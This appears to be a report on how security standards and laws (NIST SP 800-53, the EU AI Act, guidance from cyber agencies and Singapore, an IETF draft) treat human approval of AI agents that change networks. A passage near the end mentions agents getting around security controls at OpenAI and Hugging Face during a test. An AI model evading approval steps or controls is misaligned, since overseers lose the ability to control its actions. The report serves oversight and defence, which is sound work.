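US federal agencies follow a broader catalogue of security controls, NIST SP 800-53, which many companies also adopt voluntarily. Its change control rule, CM-3, requires an organisation to review each controlled change and approve or reject it with explicit attention to its security impact. The organisation must also document the decision and keep the record for a period it sets. CM-4 requires it to analyse a change's impact before making the change. AC-5 requires it to identify which duties must be divided between different people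 and to set their access accordingly. An optional addition requires two qualified people to authorise selected changes.

Network verification fits CM-4 well. An agent can also draft the analysis, preferably not the one that wrote the change. As in PCI DSS, the controls on separation assume that the parties are people, and they include no test for whether two agents are independent.

NIST plans to adapt its SP 800-53 catalogue of controls to AI through overlays. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a complete set of controls and guidance, made by tailoring a general baseline. NIST plans separate overlays for single agents and for systems of several agents. As of 20 October 2026, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed both but had no draft of either. Its only draft text was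 an annotated outline from January for predictive AI.

NIST renamed the project only because a presidential order of September 2026 told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents. For now, an organisation that follows SP 800-53 has to decide for itself how the controls apply to an agent. The multi-agent overlay would be a natural place to settle whether a reviewing agent can count towards the separation of duties.

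### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) describes two groups of these systems, AI in certain regulated products and systems whose intended purpose is listed in Annex III. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the list includes systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure.

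The second route therefore applies to a network agent only if two conditions are met. One is that the network must be critical digital infrastructure. The Act's recitals, which explain its rules, refer to an EU list that includes internet exchanges, cloud providers, data centres and public telecom networks. An ordinary manufacturer's office network is not on that list.

To be high-risk, the agent must also be a safety component. The amended definition (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers a component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers the health and safety of persons or property. The recitals cite fire alarm controls in a cloud computing centre as an example, and exclude components meant solely for cybersecurity. A triage agent is therefore probably not high-risk, even at a cloud provider.

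An agent that changes routes in a public telephone network is harder to classify. A routing mistake can endanger people, as when Rogers's outage in Canada stopped emergency calls. But the recitals describe safety components as protective systems that the infrastructure can function without, and a network cannot function without routing. An agent that does general routing is therefore probably not a safety component, but one meant to keep emergency calls working during a fault may be. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

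Adding a human approver would not take an agent out of the high-risk class. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that, under the Commission's draft, the classification depends on the system's intended purpose, regardless of the role people play.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. The oversight measures must suit the system's risk and autonomy. Article 14 does not require prior approval of every action, and it requires confirmation by two people only for certain biometric systems. Reviewing actions afterward could therefore be enough for some network repairs.

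Under Article 26, the company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. A company that builds an agent for its own use also has the provider's duties.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties for systems listed in Annex III would have started a few days later.

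| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed in Annex III, including critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates and mentions a grace period for some older systems. A telecom operator unsure about its routing agent therefore has about a year to find out.

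### Advice from cyber agencies and Singapore

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its US, British, Canadian and New Zealand partners has no legal force, but it is stricter than the laws. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, that rules out most firewall changes. But the guidance also recommends that a person approve agents' high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never took any. Because the agencies also recommend expanding an agent's autonomy in stages, the most sensible reading is that companies should start with low-risk tasks and add the stronger controls if they later give agents riskier ones.

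The agencies list outbound network traffic, system resets and the deletion of critical records among the actions that should have a human checkpoint. That conflicts with TRM Labs' plan to automatically merge some additions to its list of permitted outside addresses. For moderate stakes, the agencies accept approval by several agents but do not require the agents to use different models, so a company could use three copies of one model and gain little protection against shared errors.

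The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) recommends human approval for any high-impact or state-changing action. A new firewall rule clearly changes a system's state, but it is less clear whether dismissing an alert does. The agency also tells companies to check AI output against evidence before acting on it, which should cover dismissals. But in its own example of a security operations centre, staff come to trust a platform that suppresses false positives, and nobody re-examines the alerts it suppressed.

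The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* for Australian government bodies is less strict than the Signals Directorate's advice. It accepts either human-in-the-loop or human-on-the-loop oversight, provided that people can intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions. An agency could therefore let an agent make a reversible network change while somebody watches. The Signals Directorate's advice would allow that only if the change was also narrow and approved in advance.

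Singapore's government published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026 (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes it as a guide to best practice. FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI* describes two steps that matter for network and ticket work: limiting an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before deployment, and defining "significant checkpoints" at which a person must approve. The company has to decide which firewall changes are significant.

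An approval step protects a network only if the agent cannot get around it. During a test for which OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards, agents got around security controls at OpenAI and Hugging Face. Commenting on the incident in July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its advice to require approval for higher-risk actions, but also called for isolation and several overlapping controls.

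### A draft framework for network management

*A Framework for LLM Agent-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop* (Cui, Xing and Zhang, 2026) is the most detailed text on agents that change networks, but it has the least authority. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit, and nobody has to comply with it even though it contains words such as "MUST". Cui, Xing and Zhang proposed the design in July 2026 to a research group associated with the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft expires on 2 January 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

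In the proposed design, a request passes through these steps:

1. A telemetry module collects data from the network and adds explanations from manuals and data models, so that the language model does not have to guess what a field means.
2. An agent set up for one type of task retrieves relevant documents, calls tools if necessary, and proposes a configuration with a confidence score from 0 to 100.
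3. Ordinary code checks the configuration's syntax and whether the agent has permission for the operation. If a check fails, the agent receives the reasons and tries again.
4. An operator checks the proposal against the goal, company policy and security needs, then approves, changes, rejects or defers it.
5. The existing management system applies the approved configuration, and the audit module keeps the record.

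The checks in step 3 would not stop the rule that admits a client's whole segment, because its syntax is correct and the agent may have permission to propose it. Cui and colleagues recommend simulating configurations and mention Batfish as a tool an agent can call, but they require only the syntax and permission checks before approval. The operator therefore has to notice the excess access, much as the engineer does in Red Hat's workflow.

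The operator also sees the agent's reasons and a forecast of what will happen without the change, such as a rise in packet loss. This could help an operator who doubts that the change is necessary, but it could also push a tired operator towards approval, especially without a matching forecast of what the change might break. Cui and colleagues list as open questions how to make review more than a formality, how to avoid automation bias and when to require a second approver.

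### What the records can prove

The texts differ in whom they bind and what records they require or recommend.

| Text | Who has to comply | What the record should contain |
|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | Companies that handle card data | Allowed ports with reasons and approvals; documents that match each change; proof of the six-monthly reviews |
| SP 800-53 | US federal agencies | Decisions on controlled changes |
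| EU AI Act | Providers and users of high-risk systems, from the new dates | Automatic logs of the system's operation |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Nobody | Exchanges between agents, tool calls, retrieved information and changes in privileges |
| Cui and colleagues | Nobody | Inputs, model, output, risk level, operator's decision and final command |

To test change records under PCI DSS, an assessor looks at the actual firewall settings, finds recent changes and traces each one back to its documents. This catches changes that bypassed the process, which an assessor who started from the tickets would miss. A company can check triage the same way, by starting from the alerts its detection tools raised and looking for a recorded decision on each.

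Records also need protection from the agents they describe. The allied agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person approve any request to delete them. Each agent should have its own identity, so that anyone reading a log can tell its actions from those of an engineer or another agent. The agencies admit that complete logs are hard to use because they are long and repetitive.

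The Internet-Draft's text requires an entry for the input data and the risk level, but the formal data model in its appendix has no field for either. The model also leaves out "defer" as a possible decision. All its fields are optional, including the operator's name, so a system could store a valid record that does not identify who approved the change.

Even a complete record proves only that someone approved a change, and reviewers often miss an agent's mistakes. A company can meet every approval rule described here even if its reviewer approves every change. The PCI council's principles, the allied guidance and the Internet-Draft all recommend human approval without citing a measurement of how often approvers catch errors. PCI DSS explains the purpose of each requirement, but the explanation doesn't test whether the requirement works. Article 14 of the AI Act mentions automation bias but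 sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch. The allied guidance acknowledges this lack of evidence most directly, saying that current methods are too limited to validate agents' security reliably.

### Attacks that move faster than approvals

The main practical objection to prior approval is that it is too slow. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers use AI to automate their work, which leaves defenders less time to respond. If an analyst takes ten minutes to approve isolating an infected computer, the attacker has ten more minutes to reach other machines.

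This is a good argument for letting agents restrict access quickly, but not for letting them open ports or dismiss alerts without review, because neither action stops an attack. The PCI Security Standards Council similarly accepts that an AI system may isolate machines or slow traffic during an attack before anyone approves it. The Australian Signals Directorate would allow actions without case-by-case approval if they are narrow, reversible and approved in advance. Cui and colleagues are more cautious. In their example of an attack that floods a network with traffic, an operator still reviews the proposed filter, because it may also block legitimate customers.

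A simple model shows what the choice depends on. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is a real attack, *a* the harm per minute from an attack that continues, and *b* the harm per minute from blocking something harmless. If a person decides after *t* minutes, waiting costs *p* × *a* × *t* on average, and blocking first costs (1 − *p*) × *b* × *t*. Blocking first is better when

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *b* / *a*.

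Whether an agent should block before review depends on how often it is right and how the harm of an attack compares with that of a wrongful block. The length of the review cancels out, because a delay prolongs a wrongful block as much as an attack. If ten in every 10,000 alerts are attacks, about 8% of AIDA's escalations would be real, so blocking first makes sense only if an attack does at least 12 times as much harm per minute as a wrongful block. For Direct-Prompt, which raises far fewer false alarms, the threshold is about 1.6 times. Isolating an employee's laptop will often meet the 12-times threshold, but isolating a payment server may not.

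The model assumes that harm builds up steadily and that lifting a block ends its effects. Ransomware can do most of its damage in the first few minutes, which favours blocking, but the PCI council warns that automatic blocking could make denial-of-service attacks easier. For example, an attacker might send suspicious traffic that appears to come from a company's payment processor, so that the agent blocks the processor and stops the company's sales. Ordinary code should therefore limit how many systems an agent can isolate, protect a short list of essential connections, and lift each block after a set time unless a person confirms it.
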